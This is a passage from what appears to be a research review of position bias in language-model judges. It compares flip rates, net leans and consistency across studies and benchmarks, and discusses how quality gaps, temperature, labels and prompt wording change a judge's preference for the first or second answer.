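| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 0.89 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
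| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.77 | 0.79 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.47 | −0.03 | +0.25 |

Consistency runs from 0.57 to 0.82 on MT-Bench and from 0.23 to 0.89 on DevBench. The two scores together show how the inconsistent pairs split between the two slots. Claude 3 Haiku was inconsistent on 77 of every 100 DevBench pairs, and favored the second slot in about 76 of those. Shi and colleagues also tested seven more open models. One of them, Llama 4 Scout, was even less consistent on DevBench, at 0.12, and favored the second slot in nearly all of its inconsistent pairs. It scored 0.79 on MT-Bench, better than most judges in the table, so testing it only on general questions would not have revealed the problem.

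A judge's lean can also change between benchmarks while its consistency stays about the same. GPT-4 was inconsistent on 18 of every 100 MT-Bench pairs, favoring the second slot by about 10 to 8. On DevBench it was inconsistent on 17 of every 100, favoring the first slot by about 15 to 2. Shi and colleagues correctly report that the preferred slot reverses between benchmarks for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but both judges had almost no lean on MT-Bench. None of the 22 judges has a fairness score above +0.1 on one benchmark and below −0.1 on the other. The larger changes are leans that appear or disappear. For example, Gemini 1.0 Pro's score went from +0.30 to −0.05, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's went from +0.01 to +0.22.

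Part of the difference between the benchmarks may come from their rules on ties, since allowing ties can change both scores even on the same material. The judges could declare a tie on only one benchmark, and the paper is inconsistent about which. It is DevBench in the description of the experiment but MT-Bench in the appendix.

Consistency also varied by task within each benchmark. GPT-4o was more consistent than GPT-4 on MT-Bench's coding questions but less consistent on other tasks. On DevBench, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were all more consistent than GPT-4 on architecture, but GPT-4 was the most consistent on sequence diagrams, which show the order in which a program's parts exchange messages. Each DevBench task had only 80 pairs per judge, so small differences there mean little. In a regression, the judge, the task and the quality gap between answers all predicted position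 bias, while answer length was only very weakly related to it.

Judges with similar overall scores often disagreed about individual pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose differently from the GPT-4 models on about 40 percent of MT-Bench pairs, although it was only slightly less consistent than GPT-4 Turbo. But at least 12 of the 15 judges gave the same verdict on more than half of the pairs.

### Judges released from 2024 to 2026

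In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges, ten of which were recent models at the time, on MT-Bench pairs in both orders. This gives the size of each judge's net lean but not its direction. For 17 of the judges, they also measured the share of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order, using both MT-Bench and JudgeBench. JudgeBench has 350 harder pairs in subjects such as mathematics and coding, labelled by which answer is correct rather than which one people preferred. The share includes changes to or from a tie, so it can be higher than the flip rate. The table shows 13 of the judges, from the smallest lean to the largest.

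| Judge | Net lean (size only), MT-Bench | Verdict changed, MT-Bench | Verdict changed, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | not measured | not measured |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
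| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

These judges were much steadier on MT-Bench than those Shi and colleagues tested. The average judge changed its verdict on about 10 percent of pairs, and the two best on fewer than 4 percent. Better models are only part of the reason, because Llama 3.3 70B was inconsistent on 20 percent of MT-Bench pairs in the earlier study and on 8 percent in this one. The earlier study ran at a higher temperature, and Llama's repetition stability there, 0.96, implies that its verdict would flip by chance on about 8 percent of pairs. The two studies also used different prompts and selected answers differently.

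On JudgeBench the average rose to about 17 percent. The increase was largest for older and smaller judges. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini changed their verdicts about three times as often as on MT-Bench. Four of the 17 judges were more consistent on JudgeBench's harder pairs, most clearly Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were also the two most accurate judges there.

A judge can have a small net lean and still change its verdict often when the answers are swapped. MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B changed their verdicts on 18 and 19 percent of MT-Bench pairs, respectively, but Qwen's net lean was nearly ten times as large. Nearly all of Qwen's changes went the same way, while MiniMax's mostly canceled out. Some of MiniMax's changes were probably noise, since its verdicts were the least repeatable of the 17 judges' and Qwen's were the most. Ranking the judges by net lean alone would place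 MiniMax in the top third, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which changed its verdict about a fifth as often.

The sizes of the leans should be read with some caution because they don't fit the flip rates in the other column. Without ties, the net lean can be at most half the flip rate. That limit would be about 0.095 for Qwen 3 8B, but its published lean is 0.192, and nine of the 17 judges exceed their limits in the same way. Ties could be the cause, since MT-Bench allows them. The leans could also have been calculated on a scale twice as wide, which would explain why the most one-sided judges have leans almost equal to their flip rates. If the scale is the cause, the order of the judges is right and every lean should be halved.

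### The same judge on different texts

When Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare summaries of the same source text, nearly every verdict that changed with the order favored the summary shown second, although the model's results in that table look unremarkable. They tested three judges at temperature 0, told them to reply with a single letter, and allowed a third letter for a tie.

| Judge | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Other inconsistent pairs |
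|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |

The last column evidently counts pairs with a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Zhang and colleagues don't give the total number of pairs for these counts. If it was 1,000, as in another of their analyses of the same summaries, Haiku's verdict changed with the order on about nine pairs in ten. Haiku could have called any of these pairs a tie, but it usually chose whichever summary came second.

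They also estimated each judge's order term, which on the log-odds scale of *b* is about −4.7 for Haiku, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With these estimates, if a judge rated two summaries equally good and had to choose, Haiku would pick the second about 99 percent of the time, GPT-4o-mini about 76 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 56 percent. The raw counts support the two smaller estimates. For GPT-4o-mini, for example, the flips-only method gives a *b* of about −1.2 from the ratio of 273 to 27. Haiku's estimate is less certain because it depends on a single flip toward the first slot.

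Yagubyan reports the opposite bias, toward the first slot, for GPT-4o-mini. Answer A won the majority of 50 trials on 21 of 29 questions. The newer GPT-4.1-mini chose A on 17 of 29, which is within the range of chance. But the meaning of A is unclear. The paper defines it as the answer shown first, yet also gives it an average quality score, as if it were a fixed member of each pair. It can't be both, because the order varied at random between trials. If A was a fixed answer, the 21 wins may only reflect a preference for one system's answers, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-4o-mini ever favors the first slot.

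In April 2026, Lech Mazur published a test designed to make order matter (@LechMazur, 2026). He was annoyed that GPT-5.4 kept picking the first option in everyday comparisons. For the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each made the same small change to a short story, which produced two nearly identical versions. The judges, who did not know what change had been requested, rated each version from 1 to 7, then named a winner, declared a tie or said they could not decide. According to *Ingest* (2026), a set of notes on the published data, 27 judges saw 193 such pairs in both orders, which gave 10,422 replies.

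When the order of two stories was swapped, the median judge flipped to the other story in 45 percent of the pairs where it named a winner both times. GPT-5.4 with a high reasoning setting had the highest flip rate, at 66 percent. On average, judges picked the first story 63 percent of the time and rated a story 0.26 points higher when it came first, but Mistral Large 3 favored the second. One pair, about a midnight bakery, had a flip rate of 87.5 percent.

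A judge can get a low flip rate on this test by not picking a winner. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest rate, 20 percent, but it picked a winner in both orders on only 55 percent of pairs. @LechMazur singles out ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 for combining few flips with enough decisions. A judge's ranking on one set of pairs is a poor predictor of its ranking on another. DeepSeek, for example, had the third-largest net lean of the 21 judges on MT-Bench.

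No judge saw the same prompt twice, so the benchmark can't show how many of the flips were noise. But noise alone would produce a flip rate of at most 50 percent, so position must have affected GPT-5.4's choices, which flipped 66 percent of the time. Random choice alone could produce the median judge's flip rate of 45 percent, so the evidence of a position effect there is the lean toward the first story.

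In another set of comparisons, the flips went strongly in both directions. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had language models compare a human and a model description of the same product, research paper or film, in both orders. They reported that the judges preferred descriptions by other models to those by people, a pattern they called AI–AI bias. Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed the data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, including 27 runs that recorded which position the judge chose. The judges were older models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B.

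In the median run, the judge picked the same slot in both orders on 40 percent of items, and the figure ranged from 8 to 84 percent. The preferred slot also varied. GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11 percent of the time when it judged GPT-4's film summaries, while Llama 3.1 70B chose the first 92 percent of the time when it judged product descriptions by Mixtral, another open model. As with the stories, some of these flips could be chance, but in 18 of the 27 runs, the model's text won at a significantly different rate when it came first than when it came second.

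A judge's position bias sometimes changed between runs of the same comparison. In two runs on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first film summary 11 percent of the time in one and 49 percent in the other. The number of unusable replies also varied between runs of this comparison, from 22 to 142. Whatever the cause, a single run would have shown either a severe bias or almost none.

Flips this frequent can hide real preferences. If a judge follows position on 40 percent of items and prefers the model's text on 80 percent of the rest, the model's overall share of wins is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68 percent. The 50 is there because the items decided by position split evenly when both orders are counted. Żatuchin found that removing such items changed the model's share of wins by 14.5 percentage points on average, and by as much as 42.

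### Why the figures disagree

An average flip rate of 10 percent on MT-Bench and a median of 45 percent on edited stories are compatible even if a judge's position bias never changes, because a clear difference in quality usually outweighs that bias. Suppose a judge has an order term *b* of 0.5 on every pair and makes each choice independently. If it rates two stories equally, it picks the first 62 percent of the time and flips on 53 percent of pairs. If it rates one answer much higher, with a quality gap *s* of 3, it flips on only 10 percent of pairs, and its net lean toward the first answer falls from 0.12 to about 0.02.

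The 45 percent figure therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary answers. *Ingest* also cautions against this, and adds that all the pairs came from one combination of editors and nearly all were general short stories. The figure is still relevant to a developer comparing two versions of one system, because the two versions' answers may be almost as similar as these pairs.

The studies also use different denominators. @LechMazur counts flips as a share of decisive pairs, while Norman and colleagues count changes as a share of all pairs. Suppose a judge names a winner in both orders on 60 of 100 pairs and flips on 27 of those 60. Its flip rate is 45 percent by the first method and 27 percent by the second.

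Similar texts and different denominators probably don't fully explain Claude Haiku 4.5's results. Its order term of about −4.7 on summaries implies a far stronger bias toward the second slot than its MT-Bench results suggest. With a bias that strong, its verdict would have flipped on most MT-Bench pairs unless the gaps between the answers were enormous. The material and the prompt both differed. Zhang and colleagues asked only for a letter, while Norman and colleagues' judges also gave reasons. No study here varied only one of these factors for this judge, so the cause is unknown.

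### Size, family and reasoning

Smaller models tend to have more position bias than larger ones from the same developer. In the additional tests by Shi and colleagues, Qwen2.5 72B had a consistency of 0.77 on MT-Bench and 0.81 on DevBench, compared with 0.55 and 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku was far less consistent than Claude 3 Opus, and Llama 3.1 8B was far less consistent than Llama 3.1 405B. In the newer tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a net lean of 0.125, compared with 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

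Larger models don't always show less position bias. Llama 3.3 70B was more consistent than Llama 3.1 405B on both benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini favored one position about as strongly as GPT-4o in the tests by Norman and colleagues, and GPT-5.4-mini did so less than GPT-5.4, although it changed its verdict slightly more often. Models of different sizes also differ in their training, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size.

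Knowing a judge's developer does little to predict which slot it will favor. All four Claude models in the table from Shi and colleagues favored the second slot on both benchmarks, and so did Claude Haiku 4.5 on summaries, but Claude-v1 strongly favored the first in 2023. Among OpenAI's models on DevBench, GPT-4 and GPT-4o favored the first slot and GPT-4 Turbo the second. The amount of bias also varies within families, as the two Gemini 2.5 models show. Norman and colleagues found the lowest average lean among Anthropic's recent judges, at 0.020 for three models, but one of the three was the same Claude Haiku 4.5 that nearly always flipped toward the second summary.

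Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, have no consistent advantage in these results. The early reasoning model o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4 on MT-Bench and about equal to it on DevBench. Norman and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would all have leans below 0.05 because they were built to reason, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Their experiment was not a fair test of reasoning, because they turned it off in GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 and limited Gemini to 128 tokens of it, about a hundred words, to keep the judges comparable.

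GPT-5.4 used reasoning on the edited stories and still had the highest flip rate of the 27 judges. Its flip rate on MT-Bench without reasoning was 11 percent, but those pairs were easier to tell apart, so the difference does not show that reasoning increased its bias. The story benchmark also includes GPT-5.4 without reasoning, and *Ingest* notes that changing a model's reasoning setting sometimes made more difference than switching to another model family. The high reasoning setting was the worst of all the configurations, so at least on near-identical texts, more reasoning did not reduce this judge's position bias.

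None of the judges in these studies is known to have been released in the second half of 2026. The newest with a stated release date are GPT-5.4-mini and MiniMax M2.7, both from March, and the newest DeepSeek model is DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their successors may show less position bias, but higher accuracy does not guarantee it. Across the three main OpenAI models that Norman and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, chance-corrected agreement with the correct-answer labels on JudgeBench rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61, but the net lean on MT-Bench also rose, from 0.045 to 0.053 to 0.083.

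## How does the quality of the two answers change the bias?

If the order term *b* is constant, flips become rarer as the quality gap *s* grows. The table shows how quickly this happens when *b* is 1 and the judge rates answer *i* better by *s*. Zhang and colleagues estimated an order term of −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini on summaries, which is close in size but favors the opposite position.

| Quality gap *s* | *i* wins from the first slot | *i* wins from the second slot | Flip rate | Net lean |
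|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 61% | +0.23 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 50% | +0.19 |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 29% | +0.11 |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 13% | +0.05 |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 5% | +0.02 |

Whatever the quality gap between the two answers, 88 percent of the flips in each row of the table favor the first slot. The flips in this model depend only on the gap, so two excellent answers would produce the same flips as two terrible ones that were equally far apart.

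### A gap measured from the judge's own verdicts

Shi and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when the answers differed more in quality. When they plotted consistency against each candidate model's win rate over a fixed baseline, consistency was lowest near a win rate of one half and rose toward both ends, roughly in a parabola. Exceptions were common, but the same shape appeared for individual judges and on both benchmarks.

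Some of this pattern follows from how the study measured quality. It had no outside rating of the answers, so it used the judge's own verdicts. A candidate's win rate was the share of pairs it won in both orders, plus half the share that ended in a tie or an inconsistent result. The quality gap was the distance between this win rate and one half.

Let *W* be the share of pairs that the candidate wins in both orders and *L* the share that it loses in both. All other pairs count as half a win, so

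$$\text{gap}=\left|W+\frac{1-W-L}{2}-\frac{1}{2}\right|=\frac{|W-L|}{2}\le\frac{W+L}{2}\le\frac{\text{position consistency}}{2}$$

The gap can't exceed half the consistency. A gap of 0.4, for example, requires a consistency of at least 0.8, so no point on the plot can have both a large gap and a low consistency.

Suppose two judges compare the same two systems, A and B, without ties. When the answers are swapped, one judge keeps its winner on 90 percent of pairs and the other on 60 percent. Each prefers system A in four fifths of its consistent pairs. The gap is then 0.27 for the first judge and 0.18 for the second, so consistency seems to rise with the gap even though the systems are the same. Shi and colleagues pooled all their judges in the main plots, which risks this error. Plotting each judge separately avoids it but doesn't remove the ceiling on the gap.

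They considered using the win rate among consistent pairs only, which has no such ceiling, but rejected it because it leaves out the inconsistent pairs, where the answers may be of similar quality. In giving that reason, they assume the relation that the plot is supposed to test.

Their measure also compares two systems overall, not individual pairs of answers. A candidate that wins half the questions and loses the other half, all by wide margins, has a gap of zero even though no pair of answers is close in quality.

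Shi and colleagues report that position bias was more common on pairs that many judges disagreed about. Disagreement is a somewhat more independent sign of difficulty because it draws on many judges. But position bias can itself cause disagreement, since a judge that favors the first answer and one that favors the second will pick different winners when the answers are close in quality.

### Peer reviews, exam questions and Reddit arguments

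A better test needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, used the scores that peer reviewers had given to conference papers. They took 5,000 pairs of papers, each pair from a single conference, and used 20 questions to ask a language model whether the second paper was better in a specific respect, such as theoretical rigor or its place in the literature. About 77 percent of the answers stayed the same when the papers swapped places.

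Consistency rose by about one percentage point for each extra point of difference in the review scores. With 5,000 pairs, this is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the score gap accounted for only 1.5 percent of the variation in consistency.

The true effect of quality is probably larger. To limit position bias, Bao and colleagues used only pairs of papers whose scores differed by more than one standard deviation within their conference, which removed the close pairs, where flips should be most common. Overall scores also only loosely indicate which paper is better on any one of the 20 questions, since the higher-scoring paper may not be the more rigorous one.

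Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, varied the difficulty. They gave five models 7,609 reading questions in Italian, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. In the easiest version, the models saw the passage that contained the answer. A harder version left out the passage. The hardest version instead offered two wrong answers that had nothing to do with the question.

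They also used two sets of texts that people had judged. One had 14,346 pairs of long answers from WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that looked up sources on the web. Human raters had scored one answer in each pair higher. The other set had 807 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One reply in each pair had persuaded the person who started the discussion, and the other was the most similar reply that had not. The models saw the replies without the original post.

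Labruna and colleagues report how often each model picked the designated answer when it came first and when it came second. The table converts these accuracies into net leans among usable replies, assuming the researchers scored unusable replies as wrong.

| Judge | Passage shown | No passage | Both answers irrelevant | WebGPT answers | Reddit replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.05 | +0.16 | +0.36 | +0.23 | −0.18 |
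| Gemma 3 12B | +0.01 | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.09 | −0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +0.01 | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.15 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 2 | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.01 | −0.06 | +0.20 | +0.14 | −0.35 |

When the passage settled the question, four of the five models had almost no lean. Every model leaned more without the passage, and still more when neither answer made sense. Labruna and colleagues say that the bias grows "exponentially" with uncertainty, but they don't place their three versions on a numerical scale of difficulty, so the results can't show any particular rate of growth. The hardest version also produced many unusable replies, about a quarter of the total for Llama 3.1 8B.

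A constant order term could explain why the biases grow, but not why they change direction. Without the passage, Phi-4 slightly favored the second slot, but it strongly favored the first when both answers were irrelevant. Gemma 3 switched from the first slot to the second. The questions and instructions were the same in both versions, so the change must have come from the answers.

On the Reddit replies, all five models favored the second slot, including Llama 3.1 8B, which favored the first everywhere else. Labruna and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models learned this preference from online debates, where a stronger argument often follows the weaker one it rebuts. The Reddit prompt also used different instructions and labels, so the type of text may not be the cause.

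The quality gap also matters when developers use verdicts to rank systems. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that cause most of the inconsistency often matter least for recovering a ranking based on human judgments, and that the same is true of a judge's disagreements with people on individual pairs. A judge that flips between two nearly equal systems may still rank both correctly against all the others.

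### Two good options and two poor ones

Unlike these studies, *Fragile preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2026) varied the overall quality of a pair while keeping the quality gap between the two options small. It used two kinds of choice. Yin and colleagues asked nine models which of two paint colors was better for a child's room, giving only names such as "Aqua Mist". They also asked three of the models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, which of two résumés came from the stronger candidate.

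Yin and colleagues sorted the options into four tiers of quality and, except when checking the tiers, always compared two options from the same tier. Each model suggested its own colors, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the résumés, which were for mechanical engineers, nurses, journalists and real estate agents. To check the tiers, they compared the items in each tier with those in the tier below, and the models chose the higher-tier items significantly more often.

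Each model then judged one pair of colors per tier, 50 times in each order at each of three temperatures. For the résumés, Yin and colleagues added fictional names and ran 768 comparisons per model at each temperature. At temperature 1, the three models that judged both colors and résumés favored the first option in the better tiers and the second in the worse ones, but they switched at different points.

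| Judge | Colors, first favored | Colors, second favored | Résumés, first favored | Résumés, second favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Ideal, Fair | Plain, Harsh | Best | Good, Mediocre, Weak |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Ideal | Fair, Plain, Harsh | Best | Good, Mediocre, Weak |
| Llama 3 8B | Ideal, Fair, Plain | Harsh | Best, Good | Mediocre, Weak |

Each tier has only one pair of colors, so repeating the prompt gives a precise result for that pair but not for the tier as a whole. Still, the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the direction of the bias were random for each pair, a judge would switch exactly once, from favoring the first position to favoring the second, in 3 cases out of 16, and all three judges would do so about once in 150 tries. Yin and colleagues report similar trends for the other models.

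Repeating the color experiment in other languages helps rule out the color names as the cause. In English, GPT-4o-mini tended to prefer blues to pastels, and it favored the first of two blues and the second of two pastels. In Hebrew it preferred pastels, and the order effects also reversed. The direction of the bias therefore followed the model's color preferences.

An irrelevant preference can widen the gap between two candidates and weaken the effect of position, just as a difference in merit can, so a low flip rate does not show that a judge is choosing for good reasons. In the résumé comparisons, Llama 3 8B at temperature 0 chose the candidate in its favored position 89 percent of the time when both candidates were of the same gender, but only 72 percent when one was a man and the other a woman. The model had a modest preference for women, and nearly all the candidates who won from the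 unfavored position were women. Claude 3 Haiku also preferred some names to others, choosing "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although Yin and colleagues had picked common names to avoid cues about race or ethnicity.

These experiments can't show how common flips are, because Yin and colleagues tested candidate colors at temperature 0 and kept a pair only if the model chose a different color in each order. As expected from this selection, almost all the color pairs flipped at that temperature. The change of direction is still informative, because the selection did not determine which slot would win and a constant order term can't produce flips in both directions at temperature 0.

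It is less clear that the pattern applies to answers. Color names are only a few words long, and even résumés are a different kind of text from explanations or code. The irrelevant answers that Labruna and colleagues used were about as poor as answers can be, so the models should have favored the second slot if the pattern applied to answers, but only two of the five did. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first irrelevant answer about 86 percent of the time, even though the closely related Llama 3 8B had favored the second of two weak résumés.

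### Breaking ties or reversing preferences

Reversing the order of two options can change a judge's choice in two cases. In the first, which Yin and colleagues call tie-breaking, the judge has no preference and always takes the first option. In the second, which they call distortion, the judge prefers one option but chooses the other when the other comes first. Tie-breaking does little harm to a single choice because the judge considers both options equally good, but distortion makes the judge choose an option it considers worse.

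*Utility Engineering* (2025) defends the tie-breaking view, describing order effects as a strategy that language models learn for expressing indifference when they have to choose. Its main evidence comes from statistical models that score each option and use the scores to predict a language model's choices. The predictions were markedly better when the scores came from choices averaged over both orders. Averaging turns "always the first option" into an even split, which is the result expected from an indifferent judge.

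But a judge with a real preference can produce the same even split if the order effect is strong enough to reverse its choice whenever the answers are swapped. Better predictions from averaged choices therefore don't show which kind of judge made those choices. *Utility Engineering* also reports that order effects become rarer in larger models, but this fits both views, because a model with stronger preferences would have fewer ties and fewer reversals.

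Yin and colleagues distinguish the two cases by changing the temperature. They show the judge both orders equally often and count how often it picks each option overall.

| Preference | At temperature 0 | At temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The same option wins in both orders | That option wins more than half the time |
| Fragile | The winner depends on the order | One option wins more than half the time |
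| Indifferent | The winner depends on the order | Each option wins about half the time |

In their example, option *a* has a value of 5, option *b* has a value of 5.1, and whichever comes first gets an extra 0.2. At temperature 0, *a* wins 5.2 to 5.1 when it comes first, and *b* wins 5.3 to 5 when it does. Two options worth exactly 5 would produce the same verdicts, so the verdicts don't reveal the preference for *b*.

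Adding a random amount between −0.4 and +0.4 to the first option's value imitates temperature 1. Option *a* now wins 62.5 percent of the time from the first slot, and *b* wins 87.5 percent of the time from there. Over both orders, *b* wins 62.5 percent of the time. If both options were worth 5, each would win 75 percent of the time from the first slot and 50 percent overall. The randomness reveals the preference for *b* because a small advantage in value now changes how often an option wins.

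The effect of order also depends on the temperature *T*. If a model replies with a single letter, its log-odds of choosing the better answer are (*s* + *b*)/*T* when that answer comes first and (*s* − *b*)/*T* when it comes second, where *s* is the model's preference for the better answer and *b* is the order term. Near temperature 0, only the sign of the log-odds matters, so the order decides every verdict whenever *b* is larger than *s*. At temperature 1, the size matters too. With *s* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, the better answer wins 82 percent of the time when it comes first and 38 percent when it comes second, or 60 percent averaged over both orders.

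Yin and colleagues applied the test to 12 pairs of colors, one for each tier and each of the three main judges. In eight pairs, one color won significantly more often than the other at temperature 1, with *p* < 10⁻⁶ in three of them. They found similar results for résumés, where one résumé won 1.5 times as often as its rival. Most of these flips therefore hid a preference, which contradicts the claim that order effects only reflect indifference.

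They also let the models declare a tie, so an indifferent judge could have chosen one, but the position effects did not disappear. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had this option in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, and it still showed position effects.

The remaining four pairs of colors may be real ties, but the test can also miss a preference. A large order effect can bring the overall split close to even when the underlying preference isn't weak, contrary to Yin and colleagues' argument that any preference behind such a split must be weak and so matters little in practice. With *s* = 1 and no order effect, the better option would win 73 percent of the time. With *b* = 4, it would win 99 percent of the time from the first slot but only 5 percent from the second, an average of 52 percent. A hundred verdicts would be far too few to distinguish that from an even split. An order term of this size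 is realistic, since the estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 on summaries was about −4.7.

Yin and colleagues conclude that order can make models choose "strictly inferior options". In these experiments, "inferior" means that the same model chose the option less often across both orders. Nobody has an independent standard for the best color for a child's room, so the results show that the models contradicted their own preferences, not that they made objectively worse choices.

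### The same shift in people

Psychologists have known for decades that people show quality-dependent shifts like this, although Yin and colleagues believe that nobody has reported one. Koh's listeners shifted in the opposite direction to the models, favoring the second of two pleasant musical excerpts. But people who compare printed words using statements such as "apple I like more than pear" shift in the same direction as the models.

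The claim that existing theories of human order effects can't readily explain the shift is also too strong. Yin and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model has an implicit reference level from its training, and raises its ratings of options above this level and lowers its ratings of those below. Hellström's formula for people already works in much the same way, by mixing each option's value with an average for its kind.

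The formula matches the models' choices only if it gives the first option's own value the larger weight. It then favors the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. This reproduces the pattern but does not show that models and people arrive at it by the same process.

People don't always show a shift either. In Carney and Banaji's reaction-time test, people favored the first of two men even when both were violent criminals.

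A simple way to add the shift to the log-odds model is to let the order term depend on the average quality of the pair, *m*:

$$b(m)=b_0+k(m-r)$$

Here *r* is the judge's reference level, *b*₀ is its lean at that level, and *k* controls how the lean changes with quality. The judges that Yin and colleagues tested would have a positive *k*. A judge with a larger *b*₀ would keep favoring the first option at lower levels of quality, which could be why Llama 3 8B switched later than the others. If *b*(*m*) changes sign, it passes through zero, so the judge should have little or no position bias at some middle level of quality. Yin and colleagues could not have observed this with their colors, because they kept only pairs that flipped.

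A judge of this kind could look unbiased in a test that mixes good and poor answers. Suppose its order term is +1 for good pairs and −1 for poor ones, and the two answers in every pair are equal in quality. It flips on 61 percent of pairs at both levels, with a net lean of +0.23 on the good pairs and −0.23 on the poor ones. If the test contains equal numbers of each, the overall net lean and the order term estimated from the combined flips are both zero, so using that estimate to correct the verdicts would change nothing. If a developer instead measured the bias on an early system's poor answers and applied the same correction to a later system's good ones, it would push the verdicts in the wrong direction.

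## How much do the prompt, the labels and written reasoning matter?

Changing the prompt can change the size and direction of a judge's lean, even when the two answers stay the same. Labels are the part of the prompt easiest to mistake for position, because the first answer is usually labeled A.

### The letter or the slot

In *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) found this problem when they asked Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to classify 10,000 film review snippets as positive or negative. Half of the snippets were positive. The model was choosing between two fixed words rather than two answers, but the method for finding the cause works for both.

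The researchers' first prompt gave the options "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive". The model classified all the positive reviews correctly but only 15 percent of the negative ones. It may have been biased toward positive words, the last option or the letter B, so they changed the labels and the order separately.

| First option | Second option | Option the model favored |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Negative | (B) Positive | (B) Positive |
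| (A) Positive | (B) Negative | (B) Negative |
| (B) Positive | (A) Negative | (B) Positive |
| (B) Negative | (A) Positive | (B) Negative |

The first two rows rule out a preference for the word "positive", but they could still reflect recency. The last two rule out recency as the main cause, because the model favored the first option. The letter B is the only thing that all four favored options share.

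The same design works with the log-odds model if it gains a label term *a*, the push toward whichever answer has the label A. Let L₁A be the log-odds that answer *i* wins when it is in the first slot with the label A, and name the other three combinations in the same way. Then

$$b=\frac{L_{1A}+L_{1B}-L_{2A}-L_{2B}}{4},\qquad a=\frac{L_{1A}+L_{2A}-L_{1B}-L_{2B}}{4}$$

An ordinary swap test uses only L₁A and L₂B, and half their difference is *b* + *a*. A judge biased toward the first slot (*b* = 1) and the letter B (*a* = −1) would therefore pass the test, but it would show primacy if neutral labels replaced the letters.

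Llama 2 was less confident when B came before A, which Papadatos and Freedman attribute to the unusual layout. A weak preference for the second slot could also explain this, because it would strengthen the model's preference for B in the normal layout and weaken it in the reversed one.

To correct this, they removed the letter B by labeling the options "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative". The model then correctly classified 75 percent of positive reviews and 96 percent of negative ones, which raised its average accuracy from about 58 to 86 percent. It still answered "negative" about 60 percent of the time. They report results for only one order of these options, so the remaining lean could come from "negative" being listed second, the letter N or the model's reading of the reviews.

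According to *Hearing the Order* (2025), studies of multiple-choice questions have found that both the order of the options and their labels can significantly change a language model's accuracy.

Judges also respond to the information in labels. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labeled one answer as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then exchanged the labels. GPT-4o's verdicts shifted toward the "new" answer by 30 percent on factual questions from the ELI5 dataset and by 16 percent on the LitBench dataset. A Gemini judge's verdicts shifted by 16 and 4 percent, respectively. The judges also favored answers labeled "human" over those labeled "LLM", and both over "unknown". A swap test in which each answer kept its label would miss these preferences.

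### Small changes in wording

In an early test of wording, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023, *LLM Comparative Assessment*) had four open models compare summaries in both orders, using two nearly identical templates. One gave the source text and the two summaries, followed by a question such as which summary was more consistent. The other put the word "Passage" before the source text and added "relative to the passage" to the question. The table shows the share of verdicts that favored the summary shown first, averaged over coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

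| Judge | Shorter template | Longer template |
|---|---|---|
| FlanT5 3B | 41% | 44% |
| FlanT5 11B | 19% | 23% |
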